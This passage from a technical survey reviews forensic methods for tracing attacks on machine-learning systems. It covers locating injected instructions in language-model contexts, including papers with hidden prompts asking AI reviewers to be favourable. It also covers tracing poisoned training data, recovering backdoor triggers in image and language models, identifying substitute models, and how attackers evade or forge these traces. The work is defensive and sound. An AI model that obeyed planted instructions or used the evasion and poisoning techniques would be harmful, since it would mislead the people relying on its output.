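4. It repeats this with 30 random selections and adds up each passage's scores. Each passage appears in about 12 of them.
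5. It reports the passages with the highest totals.

The random selections help because attention is split among malicious passages with the same aim. A smaller selection usually contains fewer of them, so each one stands out more.

The table compares methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the first test, the researchers inserted an instruction five times at random into documents averaging about 11,000 words, then cut the documents into 100-word passages. In the second, they planted five false passages in a database for each question, and the system retrieved 50 passages to answer it. Each method flagged five passages. Precision is the share of those five that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages found.

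| Method | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall | Instructions: seconds | False passages: precision and recall | False passages: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Try each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
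| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

In the first test, each method could return only five passages, but there were about six malicious ones on average because some of the inserted instructions ran across two passages. The highest possible recall was therefore about 0.82, which AttnTrace nearly reached.

Because one copy of the injected instructions was enough to control the answer, testing each passage alone found them as well as TracLLM did and took about 1% as long. The more elaborate methods are worthwhile when passages affect the answer only in combination. In a separate test with two such passages, TracLLM found 98% of the injected instructions and 91% of the false passages. AttnTrace found 98% and 99%, and was again much faster.

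AttnTrace needs the model's internal weights, which companies do not release for closed models, so Wang and colleagues used Llama as a substitute to trace outputs from other models. For GPT-5, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages, and removing the five passages it identified cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. They also tested it on a realistic case. The newspaper Nikkei had found research papers from 14 universities with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search an 18,350-word paper of this kind and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first.

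AttnTrace always returns as many passages as the investigator requests, even if no one has attacked the system. When there were three copies of an instruction and AttnTrace returned five passages, one or two of the five were usually harmless. The investigator therefore needs a separate reason to suspect the output, or a detector to check the returned passages. One existing detector, DataSentinel, flagged every long document as malicious, including the harmless ones. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

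Wang and colleagues tested six ways of writing an injected instruction. For all six, removing the passages that AttnTrace flagged cut the attack's success rate to between 1% and 3%. They also report that the method withstood an attack optimised to evade it. This consistency is valuable in a defence, but AttnTrace does not identify how the attacker wrote the instruction. An investigator who knows the passage can still ask where the document came from and who uploaded it, which may reveal more about the attacker than the wording does.

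Wang and colleagues describe two more specialised methods for the same problem. PromptLocate detects injected instructions, so it would miss a passage that contains only false statements. RAGOrigin works only for systems that retrieve passages from a database. Tracing a harmful output to examples in a model's training data is a different problem, because those examples are not in the context.

### Which tool wrote a malicious prompt?

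There seems to be little published work on the second question for language models. Researchers have classified malicious prompts mainly by technique, such as inventing a persona, claiming special authority or encoding a request so that a filter misses it. *SoK* (2026) proposes a detailed scheme of this kind, PIAtlas, and uses it to compare earlier classifications. It covers what is visible in the text but not the search method that produced it. If a person and an automatic tool both arrive at the same persona trick, their prompts belong in the same category, so for RED the category would describe the deception without identifying the toolchain.

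Other work only separates malicious prompts from harmless ones. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that a model's internal activity, even in its early layers, distinguishes ordinary prompts from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. This resembles the victim features that Xie and colleagues used, but with two classes instead of twelve. The held-out test had 200 prompts, and its jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training data, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

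Xie and colleagues' approach could in principle be extended to prompts. Some tools optimise a prompt token by token, which can produce strings to which a language model would assign very low probability. Other tools have a language model write the prompt, and these tools would be harder to distinguish from one another or from a human author. People also copy successful prompts from public collections, and a copied prompt's wording would be traceable to the collection but not to the person who used the prompt.

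## Tracing poisoned training data and backdoors, from 2022

An attacker can tamper with a model's training data instead of computing a perturbation for every input. This tampering, called data poisoning, often plants a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a yellow sticker or a particular phrase. Someone with access to the model itself can also write a backdoor into its weights or architecture.

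DARPA's call covered training-time attacks, which leave a different kind of evidence than attacks at inference time. If such an attack makes a model read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, an investigator can learn little about why from a photograph of the sign. The explanation is in the model and its training data, if that data still exists.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger on many kinds of images and gives them all the target label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the images and keeps their correct labels, often using perturbations as faint as those in adversarial examples. Some clean-label attacks have no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular unaltered image.

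### From one error back to the training data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single misclassification and look for the training examples that caused it. They assume the investigator has the model, the whole training set and the exact input that produced the error. The method searches for groups of examples, because one poisoned example has little effect. Influence functions, a standard way to estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer, reached less than 69% precision and recall on a simple backdoor.

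The method works as follows:

1. For each training example, compute how the weights of the model's last layer would change if the model had to forget that example. "Forgetting" means giving every class the same probability, so the calculation needs only one gradient per example.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on all the other training data.
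4. Give the copy the input that caused the error. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, the cluster is innocent and the investigator discards it.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when there is nothing more to discard.

For a backdoor triggered by a yellow square, the original model's average loss on the wrong label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning an innocent cluster of training data lowered the loss to 0.02 (a probability of about 98%), while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

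Confidence in the error rises in the innocent case because poison then makes up a larger share of what the model has learned. Shan and colleagues prove a version of this. Let α be the benign share of the training data before the removal and α′ the share afterwards, and let L and L′ be the two models' losses on poisoned test inputs. If each model is the best possible one for its data, then

(α − α′) · (L − L′) ≥ 0

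So if the loss falls, the benign share can't have risen. A second proof covers training on a finite sample, but it assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. The evidence that the method works on deep networks is therefore experimental.

The table gives averages over 1,000 misclassifications per attack.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square (BadNet) | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
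| Optimised trigger (Trojan) | Faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real glasses (Physical Backdoor) | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| No trigger (Bullseye Polytope) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| No trigger (Witches' Brew) | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Altered program features | Malware | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

In the first test, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. The method would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. The poisoned images it missed tended to be ineffective. When Shan and colleagues removed the missed images from the glasses attack and trained again, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.08 points, compared with 1.02 points when they removed the same number of poisoned images at random.

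The method also helps distinguish poisoning from adversarial examples. An adversarial example depends on fine details of the whole model, so making the model forget either cluster should disrupt it. If the investigator can't discard a cluster in the first round, the error probably has another cause. Shan and colleagues tested this with PGD, CW and two black-box attacks on five data sets, and the method never classified an adversarial example as poisoning.

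### Attackers who know about the traceback

Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and the traceback method. The attacker could move the poisoned examples closer to benign ones in the space used for clustering, fill the gap between them with harmless "helper" images, or split the poison into two separate groups. These are the results for the optimised trigger on faces, with each countermeasure at the strongest setting that left the attack working at least some of the time:

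| Countermeasure | Attack succeeds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Move poison closer to benign data | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Add 10,000 helper images | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Split the poison into two groups | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

The first two countermeasures make the attack fail before they hide it. Splitting the poison has almost no downside for the attacker but also achieves little, because examples with the same trigger and aim still clustered together. Even when the attacker poisoned half of the training data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%. According to the paper's summary, no countermeasure lowered results by more than four points, but helper images lowered precision by nearly six.

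*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts traceback to models that many participants train together, each on their own data. The server keeps some of the updates that participants send during training, and the method uses these to identify who sent the poison. Jia and colleagues also found that Poison Forensics did worse on ordinary centralised training when the data was unbalanced, even without deliberate evasion. *Delta-Influence* (2024) has the same goal as Poison Forensics but uses an improved form of influence function to trace one affected input to a critical set of training examples.

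All these methods find harmful data or its sender, but none identifies the algorithm that made the data. With good records of where each example came from, an investigator may be able to trace the data to an unreliable supplier or a breached server, which is often more useful than identifying the algorithm. Without such records, the investigator has only the bad examples. If they are clean-label examples, they would contain perturbations, so the methods for identifying attack algorithms might work on them.

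### Searching for the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to search. Trigger inversion works from the model alone, or with a few clean inputs. Neural Cleanse, the method that established the approach for images, looks for the smallest change that sends all inputs to one class. It describes the change by a pattern p and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

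altered image = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each class, the method adjusts the mask m and pattern p by gradient descent to minimise the loss for that class plus a penalty on mask size. Suppose that nine classes of a ten-class model need a mask of about 150 pixels and the tenth needs only 12. The tenth is then probably the attacker's target, and its mask and pattern estimate the trigger.

Shan and colleagues compared their traceback method with a baseline that used Neural Cleanse to recover the trigger, then searched the training data for examples that resembled it. This baseline reached 98.7% precision and 96.6% recall on the yellow square, but Neural Cleanse found no trigger for the glasses or malware backdoors.

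### The TrojAI programme's results

The largest test of trigger inversion came from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Teams received collections of models and had to identify those with backdoors, or "trojans". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. The method gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds.

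The report measures success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team from Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds on image classifiers, text classifiers and object detectors. Another team scored as low as 0.61 in some of the same rounds, so results depend heavily on the method.

A detector can score a high AUC without recovering the right trigger. PICCOLO, which won two of the text rounds, lists words likely to be in the trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It does not try to recover the exact phrase. The report's table of trigger inversion results also includes perfect scores on game-playing agents, but the method described for those rounds looks for odd patterns in how an agent values its surroundings and performs no explicit inversion.

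One competition tested whether people could recognise recovered triggers. It used an image classifier with 16 backdoors, and 100 people had to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. FEUD, a method from the TrojAI evaluators, came second. It recovers a rough trigger by gradient descent, then uses one model to describe it in words and a diffusion model to redraw it more clearly.

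| Type of trigger | Recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style of the whole image | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

For style triggers, the average is no better than guessing. FEUD described the jaguar-pattern trigger as a dog standing in grass, probably because it had recovered the backdoor's target class, a breed of dog, instead of the trigger. The redrawing step can make such mistakes look convincing.

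Reese and colleagues explain that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger. It works poorly when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. An attacker can also train a model to resist it. Models with backdoors usually also react to inputs close to the trigger, which makes the trigger easier to find with a gradient search. One of the TrojAI teams devised an attack called GRASP that narrows this range of inputs, and it got past gradient-based inversion.

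A recovered trigger may not be evidence of an attack. Models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and these "natural trojans" can work like planted triggers. In object detectors, patches optimised against clean models can succeed more than half the time, while triggers recovered from trojaned models often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, compares a suspected trigger with the normal differences between the two classes and rejects it if they largely match. This raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

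### Backdoors in language models

Language models are harder to search because a trigger can be any phrase, and each position in it has tens of thousands of possible tokens. BAIT, Purdue's method for the language-model rounds, looks for the attacker's intended output instead. Backdoor training links the words of that output so strongly that a model that has produced the first tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token as the start of an answer to several harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text each time. The result may reveal the attacker's goal, such as spreading a malicious link, but not the trigger.

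BAIT scored an AUC of 1.00 in a TrojAI round, yet the final report calls the security of large language models an unsolved problem. The backdoors in that round used fixed phrases for both the trigger and the response. Real attackers could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, recover triggers by getting a model to output its poisoned training data. Their scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and samples continuations under 510 settings. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned examples. The scanner collects fragments that recur in these outputs and scores each as a possible trigger. A fragment scores well if it makes the model's output more predictable and very different from normal, and if the network's attention from the rest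 of the prompt to the fragment is low. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates.

It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a hostile sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The 47 poisoned models shared just two triggers, one for each task, so the results are much stronger evidence of how it performs across different models than across different triggers.

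The recovered trigger was often inexact. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, similarity to the real trigger averaged 1.00 for one family of models but 0.65 for another. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that worked but did not resemble the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues show that this happens because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different trigger words could also work. A working substitute is enough to expose a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence for linking two poisoned models to one attacker, because that would require the phrase the attacker chose.

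Triggers based on meaning are harder still to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so it was less thorough than the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity, assuming the investigator already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

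*ToxScreen* (2026) compares methods for finding backdoors in about 800 poisoned language models. The investigator again knows the harmful behaviour but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Gradient-based search failed to recover the triggers. A simpler method, which tried candidate tokens and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour, worked wherever the backdoor was effective. No method reliably found every backdoor.

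### How the attacker planted the backdoor

A full account of the toolchain would include the poisoning algorithm, the amount of poison and the training settings. *BEAGLE* (2023) comes closest to identifying the algorithm. It splits attacked inputs into a clean version and a trigger, much as other RED methods split x' into x and δ, then automatically groups the attacks by type. It is meant to improve scanners for other models, and was tested on ten well-known attacks and 2,532 models. The grouping resembles what DARPA wanted, but the method needs examples of attacked inputs, which someone checking a newly downloaded model doesn't have. Knowing the type of trigger also only narrows the list of possible tools, since many tools can add a patch.

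Some evidence suggests that certain training choices leave a clearer trace than others. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 40 language models to recognise when a known backdoor was active. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to produce the harmful text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later. The learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the share of poisoned examples made little difference. An investigator might therefore infer how the attacker arranged the poisoned examples, but these measurements are unlikely to reveal the other settings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also looked inside models with known triggers, and found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response.

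## Inferring which model the attacker used, from 2023

When an attacker computes a perturbation δ on a substitute model, "victim model" refers to the substitute, not the model finally attacked. Identifying the victim model would help an investigator judge what resources the attacker had. Anyone can download a public image network, but an attacker who computed δ on a company's private model probably had a copy of it or permission to query it.

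Some researchers who identified attack algorithms also identified the victim model from a short list. Dotter and colleagues tried this in 2021, as did Goebel and colleagues. Guo and colleagues' MTAA network distinguished attacks on Inception V3, ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19. Its accuracy on ImageNet pictures was 97.8%, and fell only to 96.4% when they added clean images as a sixth option. They also retrained the MITRE team's small network for the same five options, and it reached 83.2%. Attacks on VGG16 and VGG19 partly overlapped, probably because the two networks have similar structures. Joshi and colleagues later built a similar classifier for speech, covering four victim models.

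### Describing the victim model

A list of names is little help if the attacker used a network that isn't on it. Yao and colleagues therefore tried to describe the victim model, much as Asnani and colleagues had described image generators by their settings. They expected this to be harder than for generators, because a victim model influences only δ, and does so indirectly. Their network predicts four attributes:

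- **Architecture:** ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 or VGG13.
- **Kernel size,** the width of the network's filters: 3, 5 or 7.
- **Activation function,** the rule that turns a unit's input into its output: ReLU, tanh or ELU.
- **Weight sparsity,** the share of weights removed by pruning: 0%, 37.5% or 62.5%.

These options give 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations. Yao and colleagues trained a victim model for each and attacked it with seven methods: FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack, Square, NES and ZO-signSGD. NES and ZO-signSGD are black-box attacks that estimate the gradient from the model's outputs on slightly altered images.

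The parsing network is deliberately small, with four convolutional layers and about 150,000 parameters. One shared part processes the input, and four separate outputs predict the attributes. It has no access to the victim model. Yao and colleagues trained versions of it on attacked images, on true perturbations and on estimates of δ. The estimates come from a denoising network placed in front of the parsing network. After training each network separately, they trained the two together to minimise

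β · (average absolute error in the estimate of δ) + (sum of the classification losses for the attributes)

with β set to 1. As in REDRL, the second term favours estimates that are easy to classify, even if they are inaccurate.

### What each attack reveals

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all the victims are ResNet9 networks. The parsing network then has to identify only the other three attributes, so chance is 33%. L∞ attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. L2 attacks were limited to a perturbation of length 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, except for CW, which has no fixed limit. Each attack had its own training and test data.

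| Attack | What it uses from the victim | Attacked image | Estimated δ | True δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD, L∞ | Gradient | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| AutoAttack, L∞ | Mainly gradient | 74.8% | 91.1% | 97.5% |
| PGD, L2 | Gradient | 53.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% |
| AutoAttack, L2 | Mainly gradient | 56.3% | 86.9% | 99.95% |
| CW, L2 | Gradient | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
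| NES | Gradient estimated from queries | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| ZO-signSGD | Gradient estimated from queries | 42.5% | 61.2% | 84.9% |
| Square, L∞ | Answers to random changes | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| Square, L2 | Answers to random changes | 36.2% | 42.3% | 44.1% |

With the true perturbation, accuracy depends on how closely the attack follows the victim model's gradient. Perturbations from PGD and AutoAttack under an L2 limit identify the victim almost perfectly, probably because an L2 step preserves the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, while FGSM keeps only their signs. NES and ZO-signSGD used ten queries for each gradient estimate, on images with 3,072 values, so their estimates were noisy and their perturbations reveal less about the victim.

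The Square attack draws its stripes and blocks at random and uses the victim model's outputs only to decide which ones to keep, so the resulting perturbation contains little information about the victim. Accuracy was almost the same with the estimated and true perturbations, so the difficulty does not come from having to separate the perturbation from the image.

A log of the attacker's queries may contain better evidence. *SEA* (2023) analyses how a query-based attack progresses, not only the finished example. It recognised a repeat of the same attack with more than 90% accuracy. It also found that the version of Square in ART 1.14, a public toolkit, sends more than half of its queries twice. This evidence identifies the attack and its software, not the source model. The defender also has no such log if the attacker worked on a substitute model.

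The size of the perturbation matters more when only the attacked image is available. An L∞ attack with a limit of 8 pixel levels can have an L2 length of up to 1.74 on these images, more than three times the limit for the L2 attacks. CW's perturbations had an average L2 length of about 0.33, and its victims were barely identifiable from images. Raising FGSM's limit from 4 to 16 pixel levels increased accuracy from 60.1% to 90.2% with images, but left it at about 97% with true perturbations. The perturbation from a stronger attack of this kind contains no more information about the victim, but is easier to separate from the picture.

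For very faint attacks, the denoiser can fail to help. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy for PGD with an L2 limit of 0.25 was 99.7% with the true perturbations, 35.7% with the denoiser's estimates, and 35.6% with the attacked images. The typical change at that limit is about 0.6 of a pixel level, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would also destroy some of the evidence.

### Identifying all four attributes

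Yao and colleagues then used all 135 victims, so the parsing network also had to identify the architecture. These are the CIFAR-10 results for PGD with an L∞ limit of 8:

| Attribute | Chance | True δ | Estimated δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20% | 96.1% | 84.6% |
| Kernel size | 33% | 97.6% | 88.2% |
| Activation function | 33% | 95.3% | 85.0% |
| Weight sparsity | 33% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
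| All four correct | 0.7% | 73.1% | 46.1% |

Getting all four right 46% of the time is impressive with 135 possible answers, but an investigator could not rely on the network's answer for a single image. For CW, the network got all four right 79.3% of the time from the true perturbations and 19.4% from estimated ones. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the CW figure from estimated perturbations fell to 9.2%.

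These tests used new pictures but the same 135 trained victims, so the parsing network might have learned to recognise each victim's weights and associate them with the right attributes. This is plausible because Yu and colleagues had found that even generators differing only in their starting weights leave distinct fingerprints. Testing this would require several trained copies of each design, with some kept out of the training data.

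Another experiment by Yao and colleagues adds to the doubt. They trained the parsing network on attacks against one architecture and tested it on attacks against another, with the same options for the other three attributes, and accuracy fell sharply. It should have fallen less if the network had learned a general sign of, say, a 5-pixel kernel. Training on several architectures helped.

Recognising particular weights could still be useful. An attacker who downloads a standard pretrained network as a substitute uses the same weights as everyone else who downloads it, so an investigator could collect attacks on popular networks in advance. If the attacker trained their own substitute, the investigator would need a method that recognises the design, and the evidence that such methods work is much weaker.

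### Unfamiliar attacks

A parsing network trained on one attack algorithm generally does poorly on another, but there are three groups within which it works better:

- FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack with L∞ limits
- CW, PGD and AutoAttack with L2 limits
- NES and ZO-signSGD

Attacks in the same group use the victim's gradient in similar ways, which probably leaves similar traces. Square fits none of the groups.

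Yao and colleagues also trained one network on CW, ZO-signSGD and PGD with both types of limit. It did better across all the attacks except Square. However, this training set includes at least one attack from each group, so every unseen attack on which the network improved was closely similar to one in the training data. The result is therefore little evidence of how the network would perform on an entirely new algorithm.

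Small differences in settings matter less. With true perturbations, accuracy stayed between 93.5% and 95.1% when the number of PGD steps varied from 10 to 80, and fell to 89.0% at worst when the step size varied from 1 to 2.5 pixel levels. A mismatch in ε mattered more, so an investigator would do best to estimate the attack's type and strength before identifying the victim model.

### Why transferable attacks are harder to trace

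An investigator most needs to identify the source model when an attack has transferred from a substitute. Yao and colleagues compared 27 ResNet9 victim models, measuring how often PGD attacks on each one fooled the others and how often the parsing network mistook one for another. Attacks transferred easily between models that differed only in sparsity, and the network often confused those models. Attacks on ReLU models transferred less well to tanh and ELU models, and the network seldom confused ReLU models with these. Despite its errors, the network's most common prediction was the correct model.

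Both results depend on how similar the models' gradients are. Suppose two models have the gradients (3, −1, 0.5) and (2, −1, 1) for the same image. The signs match, so FGSM with a limit of 2 produces (2, −2, 2) for both. The attack works equally well on either model, and nobody could tell from δ which one the attacker used. If the second gradient were (−1, −1, 2), FGSM would produce (−2, −2, 2), which is easy to distinguish from the first model's perturbation. The first model's perturbation would then raise the second model's loss by only 4, compared with 8 for the second model's own perturbation. Yao and colleagues confirmed on two pairs of models that gradients were more similar where attacks transferred easily.

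This is a problem for investigators, because attackers prefer substitute models from which attacks transfer well. But the most easily confused models in this test were nearly identical variants of each other, so a wrong guess could still have the right activation function and kernel size.

Attack algorithms designed to transfer better made less difference. MI-FGSM carries momentum from one gradient step to the next, and DMI-FGSM also varies the input at random. With true perturbations, accuracy was 95.1% for ordinary PGD, 94.3% for MI-FGSM and 90.9% for DMI-FGSM. With estimated perturbations, all three were between 81.9% and 83.2%.

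An adversarially trained victim model is much harder to identify. Its gradients are smaller, and Yao and colleagues think this leaves less information to distinguish one model from another. A parsing network trained on attacks against ordinary models also did poorly on attacks against adversarially trained ones, and vice versa.

Knowing the source model could help a defender choose a replacement for the model under attack. In Yao and colleagues' test, every attack succeeded when the target had the same attributes as the source. The target classified 10.9% of attacked images correctly when only its sparsity was changed, 31.2% when only its kernel size was changed, and 50.1% when only its activation function was changed. Changing all three raised this to 66.3%, and accuracy on benign images was still about 91%. This protects against attacks the attacker has already computed, but they could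 compute new ones using a model more similar to the replacement.

### Transformers and large models

Yao and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks, and there appear to be no published tests of similar methods on vision transformers or on large models that handle both images and text. *Protego* (2025) studies six attacks on three vision transformers, but it detects attacks without identifying their source. Attackers targeting large models may also use several substitute models at once. *JECA^2* (2026) found that perturbations computed jointly on two models transferred better than those computed on one. Such a perturbation has no single source model, so a parsing network that must choose one architecture could give at best a partial answer.

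### Making each copy of a model traceable

Unlike other investigators, a company that distributes a model to many customers can design the copies to be traceable. Zhang, Tann and Chang (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users*, point out that if every buyer gets an identical copy, an attack found on one works on all. No method could then identify the source copy from the perturbation δ, since every copy would have produced the same one. The seller therefore has to make the copies differ.

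An early example is *Sitatapatra* (2019), a system meant for detecting attacks. It builds a different polynomial into each copy of a model, and this often made it possible to tell which copy had produced an adversarial example. The paper compares this to "traitor tracing" in cryptography, which identifies the customer whose copy someone has misused. A simple classifier trained on 5,000 examples could identify the copy, more easily for coarse attacks with large changes.

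Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, designed copies specifically for tracing. Their example is a malicious owner of a self-driving car who uses the car's own model to design a defaced road sign, then puts the sign where it will mislead other cars. Each buyer can see only the label that their copy returns. The output of copy i is

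Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α · Tᵢ(x)

where C is the main classifier, which all copies share, and Tᵢ is a smaller network called a tracer. Fang and colleagues train the tracer so that slight noise changes its output greatly. An attacker looking for an easy way to change the label will therefore tend to exploit the tracer. All the tracers have the same weights, but each copy assigns their outputs to labels in a different order.

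To trace an attack, the investigator runs the image through every copy. The highest-scoring label is probably the attacker's, and the second highest is probably the original. For each copy, the investigator subtracts the tracer's score for the original label from its score for the attacker's label. The copy with the largest difference is the likely source, because the attacker adjusted the image to exploit that copy's tracer.

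With five copies and α = 0.15, the method identified the copy the attacker used 90.2% to 98.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These results covered four black-box attacks, two collections of traffic signs and small photographs, and a subset of ImageNet. Adding the tracers lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. With ten copies, tracing accuracy was still above 96% in the main test on CIFAR-10.

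Many of these attacks were easy to trace because they worked on only one copy. Of 1,000 examples made with an attack called HopSkipJump, 892 fooled only the source copy, and the method traced all of them. It traced 97.3% of the examples overall, but only 75% of the 108 that also fooled another copy, which are the ones a malicious buyer could use against other buyers. For another attack, QEBA, 342 examples fooled another copy, and the method traced 94% of them.

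The method also depends on keeping the model's internals secret. A buyer who extracted the weights could attack the shared classifier C directly and avoid the tracer. An attacker who used an unrelated substitute model would also leave no trace of any copy.

### Hidden pixels

Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, give each copy of the model a random mask that hides certain pixels from it. Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024), in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, explain that this works because a hidden pixel can't affect the copy's answer, so the gradient at that pixel is zero and the attack changes the pixel very little.

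If the investigator has the original image, they can subtract it from the attacked image to get δ, then average the size of the changes at each copy's hidden pixels. The copy with the lowest average is the likely source. For example, suppose an attack changes four pixels by 8, 0, 7 and 1. A copy that hides the second and fourth pixels has an average of 0.5, while one that hides the first and fourth has 4.5, so the copy with 0.5 is the likelier source. Cheng and colleagues also developed a version that does not need the original image.

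The seller retrains only the first few layers for each buyer, so each extra copy takes little compute. A demonstration in the paper's published code uses 50 copies and one adversarial example from each. The code discards any example that fools only its source copy, which excludes the easy cases that raised Fang and colleagues' overall figure.

### Buyers who work together

Both methods assume a single malicious buyer. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) distinguishes replication attacks, which reuse an example from one copy, from collusion attacks, which combine information from several. When Fang and colleagues computed attacks on two copies in alternation, tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. The combined attack relied less on either tracer and more on the shared classifier. Giving each copy a different main classifier raised accuracy back to 97.5% but requires training more networks. According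 to *BlackCATT* (2026), watermarks meant to identify who leaked a copy of a model are also vulnerable to collusion.

Collusion also defeats the basic masking method. If two buyers average their adversarial examples, a pixel hidden from only one of them still changes by half as much as it did in the other buyer's example. Only the pixels hidden from both stay almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues therefore choose the masks so that every group of buyers, up to a fixed size, has a different set of hidden pixels in common. The investigator looks for the group whose shared hidden pixels changed least.

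This assumes that the investigator knows how many buyers took part, and the number of groups to check grows quickly as that number rises. With 50 copies, there are 1,225 possible pairs but more than two million groups of five.

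## Hidden and forged traces, and the step from tool to attacker

Buyers who collude to defeat a tracing scheme exploit their knowledge of how it works. Most of the accuracies reported so far come from tests in which nobody tried to hide anything. The adaptive attack on CDD-RED was an exception.

An attacker can remove a trace so that the investigator names the wrong tool, or forge another tool's trace so that the investigator blames that tool in particular. Researchers have studied removal and forgery mainly on the fingerprints of image generators, and there appear to be no comparable tests on the signatures of attack algorithms.

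### Removing and forging fingerprints

Yao and Juarez (2025), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested 14 published methods of identifying the generator behind an image. (Kai Yao, of the University of Edinburgh, is not the Yuguang Yao who wrote the dissertation on RED.) Each method had to choose among 12 generators of faces: six GANs, three diffusion models and three variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures and rebuild them. The attackers had one of three levels of knowledge:

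- **The whole method.** The attacker follows the gradient of the identification method, as in a PGD attack on any classifier. Some methods include steps that have no gradient, such as counting pixel pairs. The attacker then uses a smooth approximation, or trains a network to imitate those steps.
- **Only the list of candidate generators.** The attacker collects images from each generator, trains a classifier on them, attacks that classifier, and hopes that the result transfers.
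- **Nothing.** The attacker makes an ordinary edit, such as compressing the file. This can remove a fingerprint but can't imitate a chosen one.

The gradient-based attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2.5% of the full range, or about 6 levels. Yao and Juarez attacked only images that the method had identified correctly. They counted an attack as successful if any of six step sizes worked. An attacker without access to the method couldn't tell which of the six had worked, so the success rates for that attacker are probably somewhat too high.

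The table shows six of the methods, with all figures in per cent. "Full" means the attacker knew the whole method, and "list" means they knew only the candidates.

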